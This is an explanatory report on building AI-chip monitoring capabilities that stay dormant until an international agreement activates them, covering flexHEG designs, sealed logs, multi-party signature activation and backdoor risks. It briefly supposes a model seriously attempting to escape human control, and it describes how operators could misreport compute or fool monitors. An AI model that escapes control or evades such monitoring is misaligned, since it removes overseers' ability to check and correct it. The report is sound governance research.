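# AI monitoring capabilities built in advance and kept switched off: activation, limited disclosure and expiry

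## What it means to build AI monitoring and leave it switched off

In writing on international agreements, AI monitoring means checking facts about the chips companies use to train and run AI models, such as where the chips are, how many work together and how much computation went into a given model. A monitoring capability is any hardware, software or institution that can report such facts. Some researchers propose building these capabilities before any agreement on limits to AI exists and keeping them inactive until one does. Such a capability is dormant by default, meaning that operators have installed it or have it ready to install, but it does not report or restrict anything until a defined act, called activation, switches it on. This act may be a legal decision or a set of cryptographic signatures.

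The case for building early is that monitoring hardware takes years to develop, while governments may want an agreement within weeks of a shock. But anyone who gains control of a finished capability can use it on people who never agreed to it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), who propose one of the more detailed hardware designs in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, concede that a global regime for controlling computation "would have significant potential for abuse". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that monitoring without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. Leaving the capability switched off is an attempt to have it ready in time without taking on these risks before it is needed. It is hard to judge from experience whether this works because, as Baker and colleagues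 note, much of the technology does not exist yet or has never faced a serious attack.

### The lead-time argument

Petrie and colleagues' design, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is a tamper-protected processor beside an AI chip that checks compliance with updatable rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that a dedicated project could deploy it within two to four years if it fits easily onto existing machines, through either new low-level software or an add-on component. Otherwise, deployment has to wait until chip designers release new chips with the mechanism built in. The paper estimates that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would stay useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on figures from the research institute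 Epoch AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts in earnest.

These are proponents' estimates, and they are uncertain. The first period is a rough guess, because Nvidia does not publish its design timelines. The second assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has; slower growth would keep old chips relevant for longer. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, because the data centres that companies build between 2025 and 2030 may still house AI development after 2030. Only the shortest times in their range would have met that target.

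Demand for an agreement could arrive much sooner than that. Petrie and colleagues suggest the trigger could be a notable case of malicious use, the discovery that a new model has dangerous hacking abilities, or a serious attempt by a model to escape human control. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that brought deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. These two cases were picked because cooperation followed, so they are weak evidence of how often shocks lead to cooperation, but the lead-time argument requires only that they can.

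Employees of the leading AI companies made a version of this argument publicly on 28 July 2026, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing here means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. More than 1,200 people signed within a day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 in early August. In the letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories ask the US government to support joint work between countries on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining his signature, wrote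 of the capacity for verifiable coordination, "Maybe we never need to use it." His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the trust and infrastructure for a slowdown or a ban "on short notice".

The letter is only limited evidence of support for dormant monitoring. It supports preparation in general, which could include dormant monitoring, but it doesn't mention chips, keys or dormant hardware. A tally that thezvi quotes put the signatories at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with senior people heavily represented. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the text is not independent of the firms it would affect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk,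 complained that phrases like "may need" play down the danger.

In a September 2026 letter posted on the New York State Assembly website (2026), state lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately" set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify independently.

A government might be able to enforce a slowdown without special hardware. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require its own companies to slow down today, with essentially no further preparation. For example, a government could order companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers, and check compliance by sending in auditors with the same access as a senior employee. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient. The proposal acknowledges that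 preparation would make pacing more effective and less costly.

This is a good objection to the lead-time argument within one country, but it is much weaker between rivals. Petrie and Aarne observe that an international agreement may have no auditor whom every party would trust to look so deeply into its AI programme. Hardware could fill that gap, although other methods could fill part of it. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work to offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, and Petrie and colleagues accept that enough trust between the main states would make flexHEGs unnecessary. The years of lead time therefore matter most for an agreement among states that distrust each other and will not open their data centres.

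Preparation also costs money before anyone has a use for it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. They guess that adding 1–2% to the cost of a data centre would be tolerable in typical circumstances, or 5% where regulation demands it. A dormant feature gives its buyer nothing at first, so even 1% is presumably hard to justify. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, still count verification technology among the "low-regret" steps that the US should take now. They argue that unprepared politicians under public pressure may choose cruder measures, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. The institute's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly backed, open research programme to develop the technology.

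### Dormant, optional, hidden, sealed

Several things resemble a dormant capability without being one, and the differences bear on who has power over whom.

The owner of a chip decides whether to turn on an optional feature. Nvidia's chip-location tool started out as optional. A dormant capability is instead activated under a procedure set in advance, which can apply even if the owner wants the capability to stay off.

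Dormancy, as meant here, is public: the owner can find out what the capability does, what would activate it and who must approve that. A secret backdoor is also inactive most of the time, but the owner does not know that it exists or who can open it. A dormant capability with even one undisclosed way of switching it on is in practice a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne accordingly list among their design goals that the device contain no backdoor for secret surveillance or control, and that outsiders be able to check this. Such a check is difficult. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, even though anyone could read their designs.

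The hardest case to classify is a system that records all the time and seals the data. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their activity for later confidential analysis. Such a recorder is not dormant, even though it reports nothing until someone opens it, because it has been monitoring all along. Anyone who breaks the seal, by theft or by court order, gets records of past activity as well as future activity. A dormant capability collects nothing before activation, so there is no data from that period to steal or to use as evidence. Petrie and colleagues hope that flexHEGs could support the claim that no model above some size has *ever* been trained on a given set of devices, which would require a mechanism that ran from the start.

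### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether someone is following a rule, while enforcement means stopping or slowing a chip used to break it. The same processor could do both, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they argue about whether such hardware is dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie sketch an agreement of each kind. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips restrict nothing. States prove to each other that they comply, and a state that cheats or stops providing proof faces retaliation through ordinary channels. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce limits, for example by blocking the training of a model beyond a certain size, and no single state can rewrite the rules for its own chips. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for verification that tampering leaves visible traces. A binding promise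 about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone attacks it. Owners can install new verification rules voluntarily, because the device's report shows which rules it is running, but an owner could escape new enforcement rules by not installing them. One remedy is an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops or slows.

Petrie and colleagues argue that hardware configured only to verify would give states no coercive power that they lack today. Aarne and Petrie add that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. But Baker and colleagues point out that other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, which would make the right to refuse worth rather little. The distinction between verification and enforcement still matters, because wrongly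 activating a verifier leaks information or causes a diplomatic quarrel, while wrongly activating an enforcer can halt a data centre. Baker and colleagues want particular caution where one mechanism both verifies and enforces, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### The technical parts

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models, such as a data-centre GPU. Developers link thousands of them together for a large training run. The run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses (floating-point operations, or FLOP), which regulators in Europe and the United States have used as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Accelerators are a convenient place to check training compute because advanced AI needs so many of them and few firms can make them. But an honest count is hard to get. In an example from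 Petrie and Aarne, a developer says that 80% of a data centre serves customers and 20% trains models, when the whole facility is working on a single training run. Another developer might present one long run as several short, unrelated ones.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device. The manufacturer can replace it with an authorised update, which might be how a monitoring feature reaches chips already in data centres. Two protections are meant to stop anyone else from replacing it. Secure boot lets the device start only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's cryptographic approval. Rollback protection rejects any version numbered below a minimum stored in the device's secure memory, so that nobody can reinstall an old version with a known security flaw. Neither protection is absolute, and Petrie and Aarne describe an attack on the approval check that disturbs the chip's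 voltage at the exact moment the check runs. On a device with no defence against this, the check passes when it should fail.

That approval relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. To make digital signatures, a person or organisation needs a pair of mathematically linked keys. They sign the file's hash with the private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the public key can check that they signed it and that the file has not changed since. A device can store several public keys and require several signatures. A keyholder is a party whose signature counts towards activating or changing a capability, and a rule that an action needs valid signatures from at least *k*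 of *n* keyholders is called *k*-of-*n* authorisation.

In attestation, the device does the signing. The chip holds a private key and signs a statement about its identity, its software or its activity, which a distant party can check against the public key. Commercial chips already offer this as part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep data encrypted while a machine works on it. Customers can use attestation to confirm a machine's configuration before trusting it with secrets. Petrie and colleagues want to extend it to statements such as that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact figure. An attestation can be trusted only while the key stays secret, because a thief who extracts the key can sign false statements that look genuine. Attestation can show which program a chip ran, but not why someone ran it. Petrie and colleagues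 note that a search for software flaws looks the same whether the searcher means to repair them or to exploit them.

### Two ways to go wrong

False activation occurs when a dormant capability switches on although the agreed conditions are not met, and failed activation occurs when it stays off although they are. Stolen keys, a software fault or keyholders who stretch the conditions to suit themselves could cause false activation. A false alarm, by contrast, occurs when a properly active capability reports a violation that did not happen. Surveillance creep, the spread of a monitoring system beyond the purposes for which people accepted it, often requires no false activation, since a government can lawfully change the conditions.

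Activation can fail because a part broke unnoticed while the system lay idle, because operators never installed the software, or for political reasons. Aarne and Petrie describe a political case in which a state secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the common rules, then refuses to sign any change to those rules, which still bind everyone else. They think this possibility alone could make a ruleset-based agreement unacceptable to key states.

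Monitoring can be switched on when it shouldn't be, or fail to switch on when it is needed, and many safeguards against one error make the other more likely. Each additional signature required for activation makes the capability harder to abuse but its use easier to veto. The first error is also easier to notice. If a data centre stops working, its owner will complain within the hour, but a capability that cannot be switched on looks the same as a working one until somebody tries it.

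### A hypothetical case

Suppose that companies in several countries run a total of 100,000 accelerators, and that each chip carries a dormant rule capping any training run at 10^26 operations. Seven states hold keys, and until enough of them sign, the chips count nothing and report nothing. No such system exists. The figures are meant to make the trade-offs concrete, though Petrie and Aarne also use this cap in an illustration.

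Spread evenly across the 100,000 chips, 10^26 operations come to 10^21 per chip. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second (an assumed round number), a run using all the chips reaches the cap in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. If the seven states took three weeks to collect their signatures, a run that began on the day the agreed conditions were met would be well past the cap before the rule took effect, so activation would come too late to limit that run.

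Suppose one company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In a false activation, its chips report a violation, or halt if the states chose enforcement, even though the company has broken no rule in force. If the agreement is in force but activation fails, the run continues unreported while the other companies hold back because they believe the cap applies to everyone.

Leaving the monitoring switched off makes it harder to count the operations used to train a model. In the counting scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, every chip restarts with its counter at zero. Because data from outside may contain the results of earlier work, they would make it wait or have an auditor explain it. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait after each stop, they estimate that reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. A model partly trained before activation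 is outside data of this kind. The dormant chips kept no record of the operations used to train it, so the seven states would have to decide, before signing anything, whether to count those operations as zero, accept the company's figure, or keep the model off the chips.

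## How a monitoring feature is kept inactive

The chips in that example don't start counting until enough states sign. Engineers could build such a chip in several ways, which differ in who could start the counting early and whether the owner could tell. In the weakest arrangement, a working monitor stays off because its operator has promised not to use it. In the strongest, the machine has a place for a monitor, but nobody has installed one yet.

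### From a promise to an empty slot

Cloud companies already hold much of the information a monitoring feature would report. To bill customers and detect fraud, they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates these records as usable today. Software that analyses such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Only a promise or a law keeps a company from passing its records to a government. The company could break such a promise without anyone else's help, probably within days. Outsiders can read the promise but would have trouble finding out whether someone had copied the records.

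The owner decides whether to install optional monitoring software, which would run on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing versions that keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model. As Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY's approach, keys built into the hardware sign a record of the programs and data that the machine loads, and an auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The owner is well protected because there is nothing to switch on until they install the software. But they can run it on some jobs and train the important model without it, which leaves the other parties to an agreement poorly protected.

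A chip can also contain a function that stays locked until the chip receives signed firmware. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that designers could add logic to cap them according to a licence. Each Nvidia GPU also reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. Some of them form a management unit that has "full access to everything in the GPU", according to a description Petrie and Aarne quote. Nvidia could presumably turn chips it has already sold into monitors of some kind by signing new firmware, whether or not it designed them for that. In this weak sense, many accelerators in data centres already have a dormant monitoring capability. The manufacturer could prepare the firmware on its own initiative or under a government order. Somebody would still have to install it, but owners routinely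 install updates from the manufacturer.

A dedicated checking processor with no rules loaded is easier to examine. It can be small and simple, and its maker can publish the design without revealing the trade secrets of the AI chip beside it. Signed rules activate it, and the buyer can find out beforehand whose signatures it accepts, which could be only the owner's, one government's or several states'. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the idea, asks for rules that authorities can update as often as every ten minutes to respond to an emergency. It is debatable whether a blank processor is more firmly off than a locked counter. The processor's lock may be better, but much more depends on it, because the processor can run any program and may see everything that enters and leaves the chip.

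Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner who doesn't want to follow the rules can block an order to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. They propose making the chip stop by itself unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months. But then the processor has to run a timer and be able to halt the chip from the day it leaves the factory, so the processor isn't really blank. It already enforces one rule, that the chip must be kept up to date.

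The last option is to leave space for monitoring hardware without installing it. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, have eight slots for storage drives, some of which operators may leave empty. A plug-in management module in the same rack could be replaced by one with a checking processor. Monitors could also go on the cables. Baker and colleagues think taps on the connections between servers would be somewhat easier to fit than taps inside the chip package, because the data rates are lower (around 100 gigabytes a second instead of terabytes) and the specifications are more open, though these taps would also capture less data. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could add taps to any AI data centre.

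Nobody can fill an empty slot remotely, and an inspector can see that it is empty. But the slot provides a monitoring capability only if the device meant to fill it exists. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres would take one to three years, and technicians would then have to visit every machine. A plug-in device may also be easy to deceive if it sits away from the main data path, because an attacker may be able to feed it false readings. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also prevented such third-party devices from reading a GPU's memory directly.

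| Form of inactivity | What activates it | Who could do so alone | How long it takes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to use a working system | A decision or a legal order | The operator | Days | The wording of the promise |
| Optional software | Installation | The owner | Days or weeks, once the software exists | What the software recorded, but not work done without it |
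| Function locked in firmware | Signed firmware | The manufacturer, if owners install its updates routinely | Minutes per chip, after months or years of development | Which firmware is loaded, and what it does if the code is open |
| Checking processor without rules | Signed rules | Depends on whose signatures the device requires | Ten minutes to three months | The design, the loaded rules and a sample of the chips |
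| Reserved slot or interface | Fitting new hardware | Nobody from a distance | One to three years of development, then installation | Whether the slot is empty |

The times for a promise, software and firmware are rough estimates. The others come from the proposals, which nobody has tried at scale. Broadly, the harder it is to switch a monitor on early, the longer the parties to an agreement would have to wait for it. How much they need the slower forms depends on the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but others would need major investment in new infrastructure.

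### Inside a flexHEG

FlexHEG is the most fully described design for a checking processor that could ship without rules. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, data and instructions bound for the AI chip first reach an interlock, a component on the only path into the enclosure. The interlock can read them and hold them back. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The guarantee processor, a small computer beside the AI chip, controls the exchange of encryption keys, so it can identify which chips are working together. It needs this information because one chip's share of a huge training run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication.

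The guarantee processor also applies the rules. It has its own clock and signing key, and it would ideally repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations to check that the chip did what the developer declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest roughly 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip for these checks. If the work complies, the processor signs a certificate that the owner can show to others. If the device is set to enforce rules, it can also block work that does not comply.

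The secure enclosure surrounds both chips. Its walls might contain a conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. The circuit that detects this change wipes the secret keys and, in some versions, destroys the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses or discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. No signed update, secret or public, should therefore be able to set it off.

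The guarantee processor accepts new rules once enough keyholders on a stored list have signed them. An update can also change the list or the number of signatures required. A buyer who checks the list therefore learns who can activate the device now, but not who will be able to after the next update.

With no rules loaded, all data on the path still passes through the interlock. The device is off only in the sense that its software does nothing with the data it could read. It may still reduce performance in this state. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fastest links between chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. Ansari says it is an open engineering question how much performance would be lost by putting a processor between the chip and the outside world.

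Many of the parts exist separately. Network cards with built-in encryption can handle up to 800 gigabits a second, and Amazon already fits its own cards in its NVL72 systems. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security processors. Basic attestation is also in use. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how processors and network chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Tamper-responsive enclosures protect some small cryptographic processors, but in April 2025 only four products held the top rating under the US government's standard. Engineers would also have to adapt the technique to AI chips that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably break even the best enclosures now available.

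Nobody has yet combined these parts into a complete flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf components, cost under $5,000 a unit and was not intended to meet all the paper's security requirements. An existing prototype relies on power measurements. Ansari lists on-chip counting of operations among the mechanisms that still need research. Dalrymple divides flexHEG into six engineering problems and said that not all of them had complete solutions. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the remaining work, excluding integration, total at least 52 person-years, and more than 90 at the upper end.

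### A log that stays sealed

Petrie and Aarne also consider a device that keeps records from the start but exports them only if someone needs to check them after an incident, somewhat like an aircraft's flight recorder. At random moments, the device would take a snapshot of the AI chip's memory and store the snapshot's hash in protected hardware. In an audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, together with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditor would check each snapshot against its stored hash, which would not match if the snapshot had been altered.

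A more detailed log would list every operation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a log would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or about 78 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits easily on an ordinary drive. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte every second, so each device would have to store its own share.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a design posted on the forum LessWrong, splits the record between the operator and the verifier. Network taps capture evidence of what the hardware is doing. The operator keeps the readable evidence, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the same system, the evidence could identify every pass of data through a model, including when it happened and on which hardware. *Fingerprinting All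 AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar recorder for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The operator could still withhold or destroy the readable evidence, but the verifier would then have hashes with no evidence to match them and would probably assume that the operator was hiding a violation.

A sealed log collects data from the start, so only disclosure is dormant. Its readers will judge years of work by the rules in force when they open it. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in this because the verifier could improve the checking software and run it again on old logs, so a cheat would have to fear detection methods invented after the cheating. But a government could use the same records to look for things that were legal when the owner did them. In another variant, regulators would get the logs automatically after a fixed delay,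 once the secrets in them had lost some of their value, so disclosure wouldn't be dormant either.

Unlike a truly dormant chip, the sealed log preserves a record of work done before an agreement took effect. In the example of the seven states, it would record how many operations had already gone into a half-trained model. If an agreement has to cover such earlier work, there may be no other technical way to do it, but the chips' owners should then know that the chips they are buying record their use even before an agreement takes effect.

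### Proving that a feature is off

Attestation can give a chip's owner some evidence that a dormant monitor is off. The chip signs the hash of the firmware it has loaded, and the owner compares this with the hash of a version known to be harmless. A match shows which program the chip loaded, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key or altered the circuit that calculates the hash. Because the hash doesn't reveal what the program does, the owner learns only that the chip is running the same program as other owners' chips if the code is secret.

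Publishing the code helps if people can check that the file the chip runs was built from it. Reproducible builds make this possible because anyone who compiles the published code with the specified tools gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. An owner could then read the code, compile it, and check that the result is the file the keyholders signed and the chip loaded. The 2024 flexHEG report suggests a similar approach, in which owners compile firmware updates themselves from open source code.

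Even an open design can hide something, and many cryptographers suspect that Dual_EC_DRBG did. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published this method of generating the random numbers that encryption software needs for its keys. The specification contained two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, but did not show how the designers had chosen them. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained why this was a problem.

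In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*. It derives its output from *s*Q (the point Q added to itself *s* times) and its next secret number from *s*P. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. Then *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, so that person could take one block of output, multiply the corresponding point by *d*, and compute the generator's next secret number and all later output. The generator drops a few bits from each block, but an attacker can try every possible value for them. Nobody knows a practical way to do this without *d*.

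Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions about the National Security Agency over two standards, one of which is Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had strengthened those suspicions. Nobody can tell from the published text whether anyone kept *d*, because the generator looks the same either way. A dormant monitor could have the same kind of flaw, with one unexplained constant giving somebody a way in even if every line of code were public and correct. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states review the design together, or create a new one, and demand a reason for every choice. They expect this to be harder for the enclosure than for the code, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography.

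The factory might also build chips that differ from the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips, and Petrie and colleagues would have inspectors take some apart. If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of the chips altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. With only 10 altered out of 100,000, the chance falls to about 3%. Random inspection is therefore good at catching a monitor hidden in every chip, but it is likely to miss one hidden only in a few chips meant for one customer.

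This calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise any altered chip they examine. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes an attack in which researchers changed only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also quotes a review of attempts to build trusted electronics for nuclear arms control, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in such systems.

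Designers can rely less on inspection. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs. The device locks if the processors' outputs disagree, so a hidden feature in one processor would achieve little unless the blocs colluded. The extra hardware would raise the cost, in their example from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. One bloc might also be able to disable the other's devices by making its own processor disagree.

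Designers can also assume that a hidden monitor exists and deny it a way to report. Dalrymple wants flexHEG's core functions to work behind a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow in but not out. In the 2024 report, the device sends an authority only what the owner has reviewed and permitted. An inspector can probably check a one-way cable more easily than a chip. But a data centre that serves customers has to send answers out, and in the interlock design those answers pass through the component that the owner is worried about. A diode also doesn't protect against hidden enforcement, because an order to stop the chip only has to travel inwards.

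### Updates that may already have signatures

These checks show only a device's current state, and someone could already have signed an update that activates the monitor and be holding it back. Petrie and Aarne concede that this would be hard to rule out. Anyone can confirm that a keyholder signed an update by checking the signature against the public key, but a keyholder who signed nothing has no comparable proof. Signing is a short calculation that leaves no trace on the key or the chips, and it can be done on a disconnected laptop with a copy of the key.

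Petrie and Aarne think that proving no update was signed in secret would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. A keyholder might, for example, generate the key inside a tamper-protected device that never releases it and that permanently counts the signatures it makes. If the count is five and the keyholder has published five updates, the device has not signed any others. This works only if there are no copies of the key elsewhere, but a keyholder without a backup could lose the key when the device breaks, which might make activation impossible. If activation needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, evidence from any three that they signed nothing is enough, because the other four cannot activate the feature without them.

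It should be easier to show that nobody has *installed* a secret update, because the device can attest to the rules it is running. Designers could also make it accept only updates that have already appeared in a public record, so that a hidden signature would be useless until someone published it. This would fit Dalrymple's requirement that the device restrict its owner only under publicly disclosed policies. Petrie and colleagues describe the same difficulty with operating licences. A state might want to prove that certain chips are idle, without letting anyone inspect them, by showing that it has issued no licence for them. That is harder than showing a licence that it did issue.

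Secret signatures would be less dangerous if there were permanent limits on what any firmware update could do. In February 2025, Dalrymple asked that flexHEG never become a tool of covert surveillance, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". Two months later, the flexHEG overview, which he co-wrote, called such limits most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then build the definition into a layer of firmware that nobody could correct. Even then, the people with the power to set rules might not agree to limit that power.

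Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the devices only for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments from owners, and to omit any mechanism for forcing updates. Being able to decline every update gives owners less reason to worry about a secret one, but it also lets them refuse an update that an agreement depends on.

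## Activation that needs several parties

A dormant monitor poses little threat to owners who can decline every update, but rivals who want an agreement to bind each other can't let each owner decide whether to activate its monitors. They need a way to switch on all the monitors that no government or manufacturer could use alone. Petrie and Aarne propose *k*-of-*n* authorisation for this and give a short program for checking the signatures.

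### How a chip counts signatures

The device stores the keyholders' names, their public keys and the number of signatures required, *k*. An activation arrives as a file of new firmware or rules, with signatures that each carry a signer's name. The device calculates the file's hash and goes through the signatures one by one. It discards a signature if the name is not on its list, or if it has already counted a valid signature under that name. It checks each of the others against the hash and the signer's public key, and adds one to its count if the signature is valid. It accepts the file once the count reaches *k*, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

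The seven states in the example can be labelled A to G, with *k* set to five. A file arrives with signatures from A, B, B again, X, C, D, E and F. The device counts A and B, skips the second B and the unknown X, and counts C and D. It rejects E's signature because E signed an earlier draft, which has a different hash. F's signature is the fifth valid one, so the device accepts the file.

The program checks only who signed which file. It can't verify that the states' agreed conditions for activation have been met. Keyholders also can't withdraw their signatures. If a state signs in March and changes its mind in June, its signature remains valid, and anyone who has collected four signatures needs only one more. Designers could include an expiry date in the file, but someone has to remember to add it. Petrie and Aarne also want signatures that quantum computers could not forge, because the list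 of public keys may sit unused in a chip for years.

### What each method reveals about who consented

With separate signatures, anyone who has the file and the public keys can see which five states signed, so a parliament could hold its government to account for signing. Being identifiable may also discourage a state from consenting if it fears retaliation from the country whose chips the monitors would expose.

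With a threshold signature, each keyholder has a share of one private key, and any *k* of them can together produce a single signature. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature. In the standard schemes, the signature looks the same whichever keyholders took part, so an owner learns that enough of them agreed but not which ones. The keyholders can also issue new shares to new people without changing the public key. This allows a lost share to be replaced without updating the chips, but control over the chips could also change hands without their owners noticing.

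The third method splits a secret, such as an activation code or a whole private key, into shares that people later put back together. Adi Shamir published the standard way to do this in 1979. To split a secret *S* so that any *k* shares recover it, a computer picks random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₖ₋₁ and forms the polynomial

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. For *k* = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and *a*₁ is 3, the first three shares are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them determine the line, and following it back to *x* = 0 gives 5. Someone who has only the first share can draw a line from it to any secret. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to anyone with fewer than *k* shares. Five-of-seven sharing works the same way, with a curve that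 takes five points to determine.

A recovered secret doesn't show whose shares were used to recover it. A worse problem is that whoever combines the shares has the whole secret and can use it again without asking anyone. The US government's Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, had this weakness. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two components so that neither revealed anything without the other. Two agencies each held one component and would release it to investigators with authority for a wiretap. The investigators then had the complete key for that telephone, which would also decrypt any earlier calls they had recorded, and only rules limited how they used it.

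Threshold signatures avoid this because the full key never exists in one place, but they are harder to set up safely. A news item from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) summarised a paper on election trustees, who share a decryption key in a similar way. The paper found that one of the few published methods for creating such a key from scratch was insecure. Separate signatures are probably the better choice for activating monitors, because checking seven of them takes a chip almost no computation and the owner can see who consented.

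### The arithmetic of five out of seven

Suppose each of *n* keyholders consents independently with probability *p*. The probability that at least *k* of them consent is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders out of *n*. The same formula gives both error rates. For false activation, *p* is the chance that a keyholder consents although the agreed conditions are not met. For successful activation, *p* is the chance that a keyholder consents when they are.

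If activation requires consent from five of seven states, and each state independently consents wrongly with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly five do so is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², or 0.0170%. Including the chances for six and seven gives 0.0177%, or about one false activation in 5,700 attempts. If each state consents rightly with probability 0.9, activation succeeds 97.4% of the time. Requiring all seven signatures reduces false activation to one in ten million attempts, but also reduces successful activation to 47.8%.

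These figures assume that the states decide independently. If three of them always vote together, the other four can't reach five signatures without them, so activation requires the bloc and at least two other states. The chance of success is therefore 0.9 × 0.9963, or 89.7%. The chance of false activation rises to 0.1 × 0.0523, or about 0.5%, roughly thirty times the earlier figure.

| Signatures required | Success, independent | False activation, independent | Success, bloc of three | False activation, bloc of three |
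|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.27% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.018% | 89.7% | 0.52% |
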